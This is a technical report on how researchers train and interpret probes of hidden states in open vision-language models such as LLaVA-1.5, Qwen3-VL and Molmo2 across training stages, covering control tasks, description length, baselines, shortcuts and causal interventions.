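# What probing open vision-language models reveals about their internal representations during training

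## Vision-language models, their training stages and what "open" means

A vision-language model (VLM) takes images and text as input and produces text. People use VLMs to describe photographs, read charts and scanned documents, and answer questions about pictures. Most VLMs combine an existing image encoder, which turns a picture into a sequence of vectors, with an existing language model, which continues a text. Further training on images paired with text makes the two work together. Several developers publish their models' weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Outside researchers can then run the models themselves, record the vectors a VLM computes as it produces an answer, and compare those vectors across stages of training.

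*A Survey on Mechanistic Interpretability for Multi-Modal Foundation Models* (Lin, Basu and colleagues, 2025) uses "vision-language model" (VLM) for both generative models, which write text, and models such as OpenAI's CLIP, which only score how well an image and a caption match. In this report, VLM means only the generative kind. CLIP and its relatives are called contrastive models, after their training method, and they matter here mainly because many VLMs take their image encoder from one.

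### One image and one question

LLaVA-1.5 has few parts, and many studies of hidden representations use it. *Improved Baselines with Visual Instruction Tuning* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2023) introduced the model. In one of the paper's examples, a user shows it a photograph of a man ironing clothes on the back of a moving car and asks for the colour of his shirt in a single word or phrase. It answers "Yellow". The sizes below are for LLaVA-1.5-7B, the version with 7 billion parameters.

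The software first scales the photograph to 336 by 336 pixels. The image encoder, taken from CLIP, cuts it into 576 patches of 14 by 14 pixels, 24 along each side. Each patch starts out as a vector of colour values. The encoder's layers mix information between these vectors, so the final vector for a piece of yellow cloth also reflects its surroundings. The encoder outputs 576 vectors of 1,024 numbers each.

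The connector, which other papers call a projector, an adapter or a bridge module, converts the encoder's vectors into the vectors of 4,096 numbers that the language model works with. In LLaVA-1.5 it is a two-layer network that processes each patch separately. If z is the encoder's vector for a patch, the connector computes v = W₂ g(W₁ z), where W₁ and W₂ are matrices of learned weights and g is a fixed nonlinear function. The connector has about 21 million weights, a tiny share of the total. Each v is called a visual token and takes up its own position in the language model's input, as a word does.

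The language backbone, the pretrained language model inside the VLM, then processes the visual tokens, followed by the tokens of the question. LLaVA-1.5-7B uses Vicuna, which has 32 layers, numbered 0 to 31. Each layer updates the vector at every position. It uses attention to gather information from that position and earlier ones, runs the result through a small network, and adds the output to the vector. The vector at a position after a given layer is called a hidden state. For the image positions alone, one pass through the backbone produces 576 × 32 hidden states of 4,096 numbers each, or about 75 million numbers. After the last layer, the model multiplies the hidden state at the final position by its output vocabulary matrix to get a score for each of 32,000 possible tokens. The highest-scoring token begins the answer.

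Each position in this backbone attends only to itself and earlier positions, and the image comes before the question. The hidden states at the image positions are therefore the same whatever the question is. Any processing that picks out the shirt and its colour in response to the question has to happen at the text positions, so researchers should look for it there.

Other VLMs differ in design, including how much of an image each visual token covers. In *LLaVA-OneVision-1.5* (2025), the connector merges four neighbouring patches into one token. *Molmo2* (Clark, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), pools patches two by two for images and three by three for video frames. It also lets visual tokens attend forwards to one another. Llama-3.2-Vision has no visual tokens in its sequence. Instead, extra attention layers, one after every fourth ordinary block, read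 the encoder's output directly, so a finding about hidden states at image positions has no exact counterpart in such a model.

### The order of training

A VLM's training begins before its parts are connected. OpenAI trained CLIP's image encoder together with a text encoder on pairs of images and captions. This contrastive training pulls the vectors of matching pairs together and pushes those of mismatched pairs apart. VLM builders then keep the image encoder and drop the text encoder. The image encoder in LLaVA-OneVision-1.5 instead learned to sort images and image regions into clusters, from 450 million images and 2.4 billion candidate regions.

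The language backbone is trained separately to predict the next token of a text, and often on conversations as well. The version of Vicuna that LLaVA-1.5 uses is Meta's Llama model trained further on about 150,000 conversations that users had shared. So in a LLaVA-1.5 study, the "language model before images" already follows written instructions.

Connector training comes next. It changes only the connector's weights, while the encoder and the backbone stay frozen. For LLaVA-1.5, this stage used 558,000 image-text pairs and took about six hours on eight A100 processors. Liu and colleagues asked a LLaVA model the shirt question right after this stage, and it already answered "Yellow." This shows that a backbone never trained on images can make some use of visual tokens, though one example can't show how well it does so in general.

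Instruction tuning is supervised training on images paired with questions or requests and their answers. LLaVA-1.5 trained on 665,000 examples in about 20 hours on the same hardware. The examples include visual conversations, short-answer questions, text reading, region descriptions and 40,000 text-only conversations. This stage updates both the backbone and the connector, while the image encoder stays frozen.

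Some models then go through preference training or reinforcement learning. The model generates its own answers instead of imitating a reference answer, a reward signal scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The reward can come from human preferences or from an automatic check. *An Introduction to Vision-Language Modeling* (2024) describes an early case, LLaVA-RLHF, which beat its baselines by 60% on a benchmark that penalises invented image content. The developer can train or freeze any of the three parts during this stage, so a study of it needs to report which parts were trained.

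Developers also differ on what to freeze earlier in training, as Palacios, Basile and colleagues (2026) show for the models they study in *Visual Instruction Tuning Aligns Modalities through Abstraction*. In InternVL2-8B, instruction tuning updates the image encoder as well. LLaVA-OneVision-1.5 first trains only the connector, on the same 558,000 pairs as LLaVA-1.5. A middle stage then updates all weights on 85 million image-text pairs, and instruction tuning updates them all again on 22 million examples. In Llama-3.2-Vision, the language weights stay frozen throughout multimodal training.

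Molmo2 skips connector-only training and updates all its weights from the first multimodal step, on a mixture of 60% captioning, 30% pointing at objects in images and 10% text. Instruction tuning follows, then a short stage on longer inputs. At the end of "pre-training", the language model is still unchanged in LLaVA-1.5 but has been thoroughly retrained in Molmo2 and LLaVA-OneVision-1.5.

### Three study designs

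A checkpoint is a saved copy of a model's weights at one point in training. Research on what happens to representations "during training" uses checkpoints in three ways, which support different conclusions.

A series of checkpoints from a single run is the only design that follows a model through training. It can show that one property appears before another, that a change is sudden or gradual, or that something forms early and later fades. It cannot isolate a cause, because many things change at once during a run. For example, LLaVA-1.5's learning rate rises briefly and then declines along a cosine curve, so the updates shrink towards the end. If its hidden states stabilized late in training, the reason might be that the model had learned what it could from the data, or that the updates had become small. A single run also cannot show whether other runs would develop the same way.

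A before-and-after comparison uses two checkpoints, one from each side of a training stage. Palacios and colleagues compare models this way before and after instruction tuning. The comparison measures the net effect of the stage, but not how the model changed along the way or how much each part of the training contributed. It also requires the right earlier checkpoint. LLaVA-1.5's developers did not publish this checkpoint as one complete model, so researchers assemble it from the trained connector and the original Vicuna weights.

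It is often unclear which model a VLM was trained from. In *Text Capability Loss in Vision-Language Adaptation*, Choi, Kim and Kim (2026) extract the language backbones from released VLMs and compare them with text-only models, which they describe as reference points rather than assuming they are the VLMs' immediate predecessors. They compare both Qwen3-VL and InternVL3.5 with Qwen3-8B. Both VLMs have been through supervised tuning and reinforcement learning, so the comparison can't separate the effects of those stages.

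Choi and colleagues also use an extra comparison to narrow down the cause of a lower score. On IFEval, a test of following exact formatting instructions, the backbone of Qwen2.5-VL scores 9.6 points below its text-only reference. Another descendant of that reference, trained further on text only, scores exactly the same as the reference. This makes it less likely that further training in general causes the loss, but it does not prove that training on images does, because the two descendants also differ in other ways.

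Controlled runs, in which researchers train two or more models that differ in only one choice, come closest to identifying a cause. *LLaVA-OneVision-1.5* reports a series of VLMs trained with the same language model, data and procedure but different image encoders. At equal size and resolution, replacing CLIP with the paper's own encoder raised the average score on text-reading benchmarks from 52.3 to 56.2, and on general benchmarks from 67.6 to 70.5. The encoder must be responsible for the gap, but an encoder depends on both its training data and its training objective, and this experiment does not separate their effects.

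Liu and colleagues made a series of cumulative changes to the original LLaVA. Its score on MME, a benchmark of yes-or-no questions about images, rose from 809.6 to 1197.0 when they added a question-answering dataset, to 1323.8 when they added an instruction about answer format, and to 1355.2 when they switched to the two-layer connector. The connector's gain was measured in a model that already had the other two changes, and might be larger or smaller without them.

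Both experiments measured the models' answers. The same design works for hidden states if researchers record them in each run, and it provides the best available evidence that a particular training choice produces a particular representation. However, controlled runs take so much compute that researchers can usually do them only for small models and with few repetitions. With only one run per setting, a small difference between settings can be due to chance.

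### What developers release

The designs a researcher can use depend on what the developer has published. A company that offers its model as an online service normally returns text without the hidden states computed along the way. Without those states, a researcher cannot train a probe, a small classifier that predicts some property of the input from hidden states. Nor can an outside researcher intervene by changing or removing part of the computation to see whether the answer depends on it. Work on hidden states therefore needs at least the weights, and its results may not hold for closed models.

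An open-weight model comes with its final weights, while a fully open model also comes with its training data and code, and sometimes intermediate checkpoints. Clark and colleagues' comparison tables list Qwen3-VL and InternVL3.5 as open in weights only, and Molmo2 as open in weights, data and code. Qwen's practice of withholding training data dates back to at least 2023, when Liu and colleagues noted that the first Qwen-VL had used in-house data that outsiders could not obtain. Google also released the weights of PaliGemma 2 without its full training data.

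| Model | Final weights | Training data | Training code | Earlier state for comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | yes | yes | yes | trained connector, to combine with Vicuna |
| LLaVA-OneVision-1.5 | yes | yes | yes | "Base" model, before instruction tuning |
| Molmo | yes | yes | yes | weights after pre-training |
| Molmo2 | yes | yes | yes, in full since March 2026 | training checkpoints advertised for Molmo2-O, stages not specified |
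| Qwen3-VL | yes | no | no | text-only Qwen3-8B, not a confirmed predecessor |
| InternVL | yes | no (InternVL3.5) | no (InternVL3.5) | InternVL2-8B before instruction tuning |
| PaliGemma 2 | yes | no | for fine-tuning | base models, before fine-tuning on single tasks |

Ai2 has gone furthest in making its models open. The code repository for its first generation, *Molmo* (2024), offers the weights of four models both after pre-training and after fine-tuning, along with training logs. An exact repeat of the training still may not be possible, because some images are provided as web addresses, some of which may no longer work, and the standard setup leaves out one dataset of clock faces. Ai2 has also released the full codebase for the second generation, with scripts for each of the three training stages, according to a 3 March update to its December 2025 announcement, *Molmo 2*.

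"Fully open" usually describes a model's multimodal training, not the pretrained components it starts from. OpenAI never released CLIP's training data, and Meta never released Llama's training text, so if a representation in LLaVA-1.5 existed before multimodal training began, nobody can trace it back to the examples that produced it. Molmo2-O narrows this gap by using a backbone from Ai2's fully open Olmo series. Ai2's product page *Molmo* also advertises training checkpoints as open to inspection but doesn't specify which ones.

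For most VLMs, the public checkpoints mark the ends of stages, so researchers can use them to compare a model before and after a stage but not during it. Where data and code are public, researchers can fill those gaps by repeating the training and saving as many checkpoints as they like. Even the 13-billion-parameter version of LLaVA-1.5 trains in about a day on one machine with eight A100s, and the contributors to LLaVA-OneVision-1.5 put their training budget at $16,000. Still, the more a study requires, the fewer models it can cover. Palacios and colleagues ran interventions on seven VLMs, which required only the final weights. When they repeated instruction tuning with only selected layers free to change, they used just two models, LLaVA-1.5-7B and the 4-billion-parameter LLaVA-OneVision-1.5, because these had public code and data and were small enough for the available hardware.

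## How a probe is trained and what its accuracy shows

A hidden state in LLaVA-1.5-7B consists of 4,096 numbers, and nobody can tell by looking at them whether they represent the colour of a shirt. Researchers usually find out by training a probe to predict the colour from many such hidden states. If the probe predicts it well for new photographs, shirt colour is decodable from those hidden states. The probe's accuracy doesn't show whether the VLM uses this information in its answers, and finding that out requires interventions.

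### Fitting and testing a probe

Suppose a researcher has 750 photographs of people, each labelled with one of eight shirt colours. She runs every photograph through the VLM with the same question and saves the hidden state at one layer and one position, for example after layer 16 at the last token of the question. The VLM's weights stay frozen. She then fits a probe to 600 of the saved vectors and measures its accuracy on the other 150.

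A linear probe computes a score for each colour:

s = W h + b

Here h is the hidden state, W is a matrix with one row of 4,096 weights per colour, and b holds one constant per colour. For eight colours, the probe has 32,776 weights and constants in total. It predicts the colour with the highest score. Each row of W is a direction in the space of hidden states, so the probe can succeed if the hidden states for yellow shirts lie further along one direction than the rest do.

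A small nonlinear probe adds a hidden layer:

s = W₂ g(W₁ h + b₁) + b₂

The function g replaces negative numbers with zero. With 512 units in the hidden layer, the nonlinear probe has about 2.1 million weights, 64 times as many as the linear one, and it can detect properties that depend on a combination of features. For example, a probe might be trained to tell whether two cubes in a picture, each red or blue, are the same colour. If the hidden state has one number for each cube's colour, a linear probe can get at most three of the four colour combinations right, while a nonlinear probe can get all four.

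The test photographs are essential because a linear probe trained on 600 examples in 4,096 dimensions can almost always reproduce every training label, even if the labels are random. Its accuracy on the training photographs therefore shows nothing about what the vectors encode. *The Visual Insensitivity Gap* (2026) has an even higher ratio of dimensions to examples, since it fitted probes to only 83 images with encoder vectors of 1,024 to 1,280 numbers.

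The test images should also differ in content from the training images. Ehsan, Penttilä and colleagues (2026), in *Vroom-Vroom at SHROOM-Visions*, trained probes on Qwen3-VL to find unsupported statements in VLM answers. Several answers could concern the same image, so they kept all of an image's answers on the same side of the split. Theodoridis, Mohandas and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Visual Concepts in Lightweight Vision-Language Models for Automated Driving*, separated the images more strictly. They generated street scenes in a driving simulator and, for most properties, tested the probes on a simulated town absent from the training data.

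Many researchers standardise the hidden states before fitting a probe. They subtract from each of the 4,096 numbers its mean over the training images, then divide by its standard deviation. According to *Cosine Misleads* (2026), without this step a probe's accuracy reflects the scale of the hidden states more than what they encode. Standardising cannot make a property linearly separable if it was not already, but it makes the fitting work equally well at layers with very different scales.

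In VLMs, a nonlinear probe often performs only slightly better than a linear one. In *The Visual Insensitivity Gap*, the nonlinear probe's advantage was at most 0.02 in accuracy. Ehsan and colleagues also saw only small improvements when they replaced a linear output layer with a two-layer one. They saw much larger improvements when they let the probe use the image positions as well as the answer positions.

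### How precise an accuracy is

A test set of 150 photographs gives a rough estimate of a probe's accuracy. The standard error of an accuracy p measured on n independent items is √(p(1 − p)/n). For p = 0.80 and n = 150, that is 0.033, so the 95% interval runs from about 74% to 86%.

Suppose a probe on another layer classifies 126 of the same 150 photographs correctly (84%), six more than the first probe's 120. The uncertainty in that gap depends on how often the two probes disagree. If only the second probe is right on 16 photographs and only the first is right on 10, the gap of 4 points has a standard error of 3.4 points, so chance could easily produce it.

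Refitting the probe many times does not remove the uncertainty that comes from using a limited set of test images. Theodoridis and colleagues fitted each probe ten times and found an average standard deviation of 0.02 across runs. All ten runs used the same test images, so that figure covers only the randomness of fitting. With 50 test images per class, a two-way accuracy of 90% also has a sampling error of 3 percentage points.

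### Control tasks and selectivity

Even a precisely measured accuracy may reflect the probe more than the hidden states. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, studied this problem in ELMo, a 2018 language model. Their probes predicted each word's part of speech, out of 45 tags, from its hidden state.

A control task provides a comparison. It assigns each word in the vocabulary a random tag that stays the same wherever the word appears, so "dog" might always count as a preposition. Grammatical knowledge doesn't help here, so a probe can succeed only by recognising the word and memorising its tag. Selectivity is the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the control task.

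A linear probe reached 97.2% on the real tags and 71.2% on the random ones, a selectivity of 26.0 points. A probe with one hidden layer of 1,000 units reached 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of 4.5 points. The hidden layer made the probe much better at memorising random tags but raised its accuracy on the real ones by only 0.1 points. When Hewitt and Liang cut the layer to 10 units, accuracy on the random tags fell to 80.6%, while accuracy on the real tags was still 97.2%.

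Selectivity can also reverse a comparison between layers. These are the results for linear probes:

| Hidden states | Accuracy, real tags | Accuracy, random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| ELMo, first layer | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| ELMo, second layer | 96.6 | 65.2 | 31.4 |
| Untrained network on ELMo's word vectors | 96.3 | 75.7 | 20.6 |

The first layer's accuracy is 0.6 points higher, a gap well beyond sampling error with about 40,000 test words, but the second layer's selectivity is 5.4 points higher. Hewitt and Liang suggest that a probe can identify the word at a position more easily from the first layer, and that it can get many parts of speech right from the word alone. The first layer's higher accuracy may therefore come from word identity rather than a better representation of grammar.

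*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, still presents selectivity as the baseline for probe accuracy. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) disputes the assumption behind this measure, that success on the control task comes entirely from the probe. A random tag still depends on which word it belongs to, and hidden states encode that. The paper's own method, which prompts a language model for the tag, scored 74.48% on random tags, only 19.80 points below its score on real ones. This made it the worst probe in the comparison by selectivity, but another test in the same paper suggested the opposite.

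Hewitt and Liang's control task measures memorisation because the words a probe sees in training appear again in the test set. Images have no vocabulary, so the task needs a substitute for words. The simplest is to shuffle the labels among the images. Nothing a probe memorises in training then applies to the test images, so even a very large probe scores about what guessing from label frequencies would give. Shuffling therefore gives a chance baseline but does not measure memorisation.

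A closer substitute is to assign random labels to something that recurs, as *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) does for text models. Its probes predict whether inserting a hidden state from a model's written-out reasoning elsewhere will recover the right answer. Earlier states recover it more often. One control gives all states at a position the same random label, so a probe can predict the label only by recovering the position. Another control shuffles the real labels within each position, and all 50 main probes beat it. A study of street scenes could likewise assign a random label to each simulated town or camera position.

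### Counting bits instead of correct answers

Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, replace accuracy with a measure of effort. Imagine that Alice has the hidden states and the labels, Bob has only the hidden states, and Alice wants to send Bob the labels in as few bits as possible. She sends them in blocks. The first t₁ labels cost log₂ K bits each, where K is the number of classes. Alice and Bob then each train the same probe on the labels sent so far and use its predicted probabilities to compress the next block. The total is

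L = t₁ log₂ K − Σᵢ log₂ pᵢ(labels in block i + 1 | hidden states in block i + 1)

where pᵢ is the probability from the probe fitted to all blocks up to i. A label to which the probe gives probability 0.5 costs one bit, and a label with probability 0.9 costs 0.15 bits.

For example, 1,000 photographs with eight shirt colours might be sent in blocks of 100, 300 and 600. The first block takes 300 bits at every layer. At one layer, the probe gives the right colour a probability of 0.8 after training on 100 examples and 0.9 after 400, for a total of about 490 bits. At another layer, the probabilities are 0.25 and 0.5, for a total of 1,500 bits. Probes trained on all 1,000 photographs might still reach the same accuracy at both layers, but the bit counts show that one of them needed far fewer examples.

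For the word vectors that feed ELMo's first layer, a probe with two hidden layers scored higher on random tags (96.3%) than on real ones (93.7%), but the random tags took 302 kilobits to encode and the real ones 173. Bit counts also varied less than accuracy from run to run. ELMo's first layer scored higher than its second with one random seed (97.48% to 97.31%) and lower with another (97.38% to 97.48%), while the two layers' bit counts remained clearly different.

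However, description length and selectivity can rank layers differently. In the same experiment, the second layer had higher selectivity (7.9 points against 5.6), but encoding the real tags took fewer bits with the first layer (96 kilobits against 115). Both correct for something that accuracy does not capture, so researchers who rank layers by only one measure should state what they mean by "better".

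### Ease of extraction and amount of information

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, object to the preference for simple probes altogether. They define the goal of probing as estimating mutual information:

I(T; R) = H(T) − H(T | R)

H(T) is the uncertainty about a property T, and H(T | R) is the uncertainty that remains once the representation R is known. A probe's average loss on new data cannot be lower than H(T | R), so subtracting that loss from H(T) gives a lower bound on the mutual information between T and R. A better probe gives a tighter bound, so on this view researchers should use the strongest probe they can train.

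Under this definition, a language model's hidden states hold no more information about a sentence's grammar than the sentence itself does, because a computation cannot add information about its input. This is the data-processing inequality: for any function c, I(T; R) ≥ I(T; c(R)). Pimentel and colleagues conclude that probing for information in this sense may not be well founded, and that the field needs a formal definition of ease of extraction.

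The same limit applies inside a VLM. In LLaVA-1.5, the hidden states at the image positions depend on the image only through the encoder's output, and they don't depend on the question. No layer of the backbone can therefore hold more information about the image at those positions than the encoder's output does, although a probe often scores higher at a later layer.

The two cubes show how this can happen. The encoder's output represents each cube's colour with one number, +1 for red and −1 for blue, and a linear probe for matching colours gets at most 75% right. If a later layer multiplies the two numbers, the product is +1 for a match and −1 otherwise, and a linear probe gets 100%. The later layer only puts existing information into a form that a linear probe can use.

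*A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (2020) measures usable information by how much an observer with limited computing power can predict. An encrypted message may hold a great deal of information about an enemy's plans, but a reader without the key can use almost none of it. Decrypting the message makes that information usable. *Data Checklist* (2024) explains that this does not violate the data processing inequality, because transforming data can make existing information more usable without adding any. A probe's accuracy measures how much information that type of probe can use when trained on that amount of data.

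Scores can also rise because the limit applies to all of the encoder's vectors together, while a probe usually receives only one. In *Signals Are Present, Predictions Fail*, Yoshida, Kudo and colleagues (2026) made diagrams of five lettered nodes joined by arrows and probed Qwen3-VL-8B for the line between nodes A and B. No single vector from the image encoder gave accuracy much above chance. In the backbone, accuracy rose sharply at the words of the question that name the nodes, because attention had gathered at one position information that the encoder had spread over several patches.

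The limit has exceptions in some models. Qwen3-VL's backbone receives features from several layers of the image encoder (layers 6, 12, 18 and 24 in the 2-billion-parameter version). A backbone layer in that version can therefore hold details that the encoder's last layer has lost, but no more image information than the four layers hold together. At text positions, the question may also supply information about the answer.

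Low accuracy is equally ambiguous, because the property may be present in a form that the probe cannot use. Theodoridis and colleagues argue that this matters less after the backbone's final normalisation step. The model then applies only a linear map to its vocabulary, so they reason that information that is not linearly decodable at that point cannot affect the output. Their argument applies only to the position from which the model produces its answer, because the model does not use the final hidden states at the image positions.

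In the review *Probing Classifiers*, Belinkov (2021) concludes that probes rarely support absolute claims about the quality of a representation. With good controls, they support relative claims, such as that a property is easier to extract at one layer than at another.

### Choosing positions and pooling them

An image in LLaVA-1.5 produces 576 hidden states per layer, but a probe needs a single vector. *Line of Sight* (2025) averages the hidden states over all image positions. *Responses Fall Short of Understanding* (2026) trains four probes at every layer, one each on the image tokens, the question tokens, all tokens and the last token, which helps show where in the sequence the answer becomes decodable.

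Averaged representations can keep much of the information a probe needs. *The Alignment Illusion in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) pairs questions with irrelevant images and probes the connector's averaged output in 13 models. With 20 categories, chance accuracy is 5%. The probes identified the image's category 74% to 79% of the time, but the question's category only 5.5% to 7.2% of the time. Since the connector never receives the question, the low score helps confirm that the procedure does not produce high scores by itself.

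Averaging the patch vectors discards their locations. To probe which way a pedestrian faces, Theodoridis and colleagues therefore also averaged the left and right parts of the image separately and joined the two vectors. If a probe fails on the overall average, no single patch vector encodes the pedestrian's direction linearly, but the arrangement of the patches might still reveal it. In some cases, mostly at short distances, the split average recovered spatial properties that the overall average had lost. From the middle layers of the encoder onwards, the overall average was enough to decode the presence of a pedestrian almost perfectly.

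Splitting the image also makes the probe's task easier. To classify which side of the road a pedestrian is on, the probe only has to detect a pedestrian in one of the two halves. Its success shows that the VLM retains information about where things are, but not that any hidden state represents "left".

Another option is to probe every position and report the best score, as Yoshida and colleagues do for their layer-by-layer curves. Picking the best of many scores inflates the result, so a best score slightly above chance is weak evidence. With 200 test images and a property with two possible values, the best of 500 independent random guessers would score about 61%. The inflation in their study is probably smaller, because neighbouring patches are not independent and the probes can also predict that the target is absent.

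### Baselines and shortcuts

A probe's score, such as the 87.8 in Belinkov's example, depends on the probe, the probing data, the model and the model's training data, so it needs points of comparison. The lowest is the score from always guessing the most common label. For an upper bound, researchers can train a full model on the task without freezing any of its weights.

An untrained model is often a strong baseline. When Voita and Titov replaced all of ELMo's weights above the word vectors with random matrices, accuracy on parts of speech fell only from 97.8% to 95.7%, though the bit count rose from 192 to 294 kilobits. Accuracy on labelling phrases fell further, from 86.4% to 77.6%.

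In a VLM, the right baseline depends on the stage of training under study. The image encoder and the backbone are already trained before they are combined, so comparison with a fully random VLM reveals little about instruction tuning. A better baseline is the same model just before that stage. For connector training, the natural baseline is a connector with random weights. A random connector that maps 1,024 numbers to 4,096 will usually preserve much of its input, so high probe accuracy right after a trained connector does not prove that its training achieved anything.

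Shortcuts in the data can make all of these comparisons misleading. When Yoshida and colleagues first trained probes to predict the colour of node A, the probes reached 100% accuracy on some patches because they predicted whatever colour was in the patch, whether or not the node was A. The researchers then added an equal number of diagrams without node A, for which the correct answer was "absent". A probe has to identify the node to get these right, and the falsely high scores disappeared.

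If the hidden states come from positions after the question, a probe can use the question's wording to predict the answer without relying on the image. *Can VLMs Actually See and Read?* (Sim, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reviews studies in which models answered questions about images competitively without seeing the images. In one counting study, models answered "two" 51% of the time. A probe can exploit the same regularities. Training a probe on shuffled labels doesn't reveal this problem, because shuffling also destroys the link between question and answer. A better test is to give the VLM the same questions with a blank image and train a probe on those hidden states.

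### VLM-Lens

*From Behavioral Performance to Internal Competence* (Sheta, Huang and colleagues, 2025) compares eight VLMs and shows how these choices affect a result. Its toolkit, VLM-Lens, extracts hidden states from any layer of 16 base models and more than 30 variants. The comparison uses CLEVR, a set of computer-generated scenes of cubes, cylinders and spheres. Five groups of questions cover colour, material, number, shape and size, and a sixth has yes-or-no answers.

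In one study, researchers averaged the hidden states over all input tokens at the middle and last layers and trained a probe with 512 hidden units on 80% of the examples. They used five-fold cross-validation to choose among 27 training configurations. For each final probe, they trained a second one on shuffled labels and tested whether the difference in accuracy was statistically significant.

For Qwen2-VL-7B and MiniCPM-o, the probes were almost perfect on many question groups and significantly better than the controls, especially at the last layer. Colour was the easiest property across all models. For LLaVA-1.5-7B, the probes beat the control by a small margin, though it was significant in most cases. Sheta and colleagues interpret the small margin as a sign of weaker competence.

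The near-perfect scores show that a nonlinear probe can extract the answers from Qwen2-VL and MiniCPM-o. A linear probe might not be able to, and the shuffled labels don't rule out that the wording of the questions helped the probe.

The low margin for LLaVA-1.5 is harder to interpret. A typical question asks what a big object is made of and identifies it only by its colour, which it shares with a small metal cylinder. LLaVA-1.5's image positions can't reflect the question, so only the text positions can single out that object. With 576 image positions and a question of about 25 tokens, the text positions make up roughly 4% of the average. An answer that is clear at the last token could therefore have little effect on the average. The other models have different numbers of visual tokens, so averaging affects them differently. Averaging may not explain the whole gap, but a probe on the last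 token would show how much of it remains.

### One new probe per checkpoint, or one probe for all

To track a property through training, a researcher can fit a new probe at each checkpoint t, with scores Wₜ hₜ + bₜ, to test whether the property is decodable there. Alternatively, she can fit one probe at a reference checkpoint and apply it unchanged to the others, with scores W₀ hₜ + b₀, to test whether the model still encodes the property in the same way.

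Suppose that the hidden states for yellow and blue shirts differ only in their first number at one checkpoint, and only in their second number at a later one. A new probe trained at each checkpoint scores 100%, but a fixed probe trained at the first drops to chance at the second, although shirt colour is as easy to decode as before. If training rotates all the hidden states at a layer, a new linear probe can learn weights rotated in the same way and be just as accurate. Later layers can't adjust like this if their weights are frozen, so a change that doesn't lower a new probe's accuracy may still affect them a great deal.

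Theodoridis and colleagues trained separate probes on two versions of the same VLM, one of which had gone through reinforcement learning. Their design can show whether each property is decodable in both versions, but not whether the directions that encode it stayed the same.

A fixed probe can also fail for trivial reasons. If training adds the same vector to every hidden state, the yellow and blue groups stay as far apart as before, but both may end up on one side of the probe's boundary. Refitting only the constants b, with W unchanged, corrects for this. A shift or change of scale counts as a change of encoding if the hidden states are standardised with the reference checkpoint's mean and standard deviation, but mostly does not if these are recalculated at each checkpoint.

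A probe's weights are also uncertain, because in 4,096 dimensions many different matrices W fit 600 examples equally well. Some of these matrices depend on directions that have little to do with shirt colour, and a fixed probe may lose accuracy because those directions changed. To reduce the risk of misreading such a drop, the researcher can fit several fixed probes on different subsets of the photographs and see whether they all lose accuracy at the same checkpoint.

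Voita and Titov mention a 2019 study by Saphra and Lopez that judged probes unsuitable for understanding how a model learns. Training a new probe at each checkpoint makes it hard to separate changes in the model from changes in the probe's fit. Using the same photographs, split and settings every time reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. Over 20 checkpoints with 150 test photographs each, about one of the 20 accuracies will fall outside its 95% interval by chance, and on a graph it can look like a sudden step in learning.

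## Information a probe can find but the model does not use

Qwen3-VL-8B often fails to match a shape in one picture with its copy in another, although a probe on its hidden states finds the match more often. Zhang (2026), in *Seen but Unsaid*, tested the model on pairs of drawings. In the first drawing, one squiggle carries a label. The second drawing shows the same squiggles in new places, lettered A to D, and the model has to give the letter of the squiggle that was labelled in the first. The model was right 41% of the time (chance is 25%). A linear probe on the hidden state from which the model produces its letter was right 64% of the time.

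*Vision language models are blind* (2024) reported an earlier gap of this kind. Probes on the image features of two small VLMs solved two simple-shape tasks with at least 99.47% accuracy, both before and after the connector, while VLMs did badly on the same tasks.

A probe learns from many labeled examples which numbers in a hidden state predict the correct answer, but the later layers of the VLM may not use those numbers. Researchers test whether they do with three main interventions.

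### Removing a direction

Suppose a probe reads shirt colour along a direction u, a vector of length 1. The researcher replaces each hidden state h with

h′ = h − (u · h) u

which has no component along u, and lets the remaining layers run as usual. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) credits this test to Elazar and colleagues, who found a direction with a linear probe, removed it and measured how much a language model's performance changed. If accuracy falls, and removing random directions of the same size does no such harm, the model relies on something along u. That something need not be shirt colour, because other information can lie along the same direction.

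Zhang removed the three-dimensional subspace that the squiggle probe used and, in a separate test, scaled the hidden state's component in that subspace by two or four. Neither edit changed the model's accuracy by more than 0.2 points, which was within the range produced by editing random subspaces. The signal that the probe read at that layer therefore had no measurable effect on the answer. The same information may still exist along other directions or at other positions, where the model could use it.

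A null result also means little unless some edit at the same place can change the answer. Zhang checked this by adding the output direction of a letter the model had not chosen, which switched 2.8% to 3.8% of the squiggle answers to that letter. Random directions of the same size switched at most 0.4%, so the layer responds to edits, though weakly. A similar check in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (2026), a study of reasoning in text, changed none of 400 answers, and the paper draws no conclusion from its steering experiment.

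Probe accuracy is a poor guide to where an intervention will work. *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026) reports that a probe on the full hidden state of Chameleon-7B was saturated at every layer, but intervening along the studied direction had its largest effect at layer 5. A probe's weights can also mislead about which features affect the model's output. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and Sinha (2026) switched off equally large groups of features in a text-only model. This flipped up to 27% of outputs when the features mattered to both the model and a truthfulness probe, but only 6% when they mattered to the probe alone.

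### Blocking attention

Each attention layer contains several heads that gather information in parallel. In one head, position i takes information from position j with the weight

aᵢⱼ = exp(sᵢⱼ) / Σₖ exp(sᵢₖ)

where sᵢⱼ is a learned score of how relevant j is to i. Setting sᵢⱼ to minus infinity for every text position i and every image position j makes these weights zero. In LLaVA-1.5, the text positions have no other access to the image, so with this block in every layer the answer cannot depend on the photograph. With the block only from layer 16 upwards, a correct answer shows that the text positions had already collected what they needed. It does not show that the image was unimportant. Kaduri, Bagon and Dekel (2024), in *What's in the Image?*, found that VLMs store global information about the image at the positions of the question.

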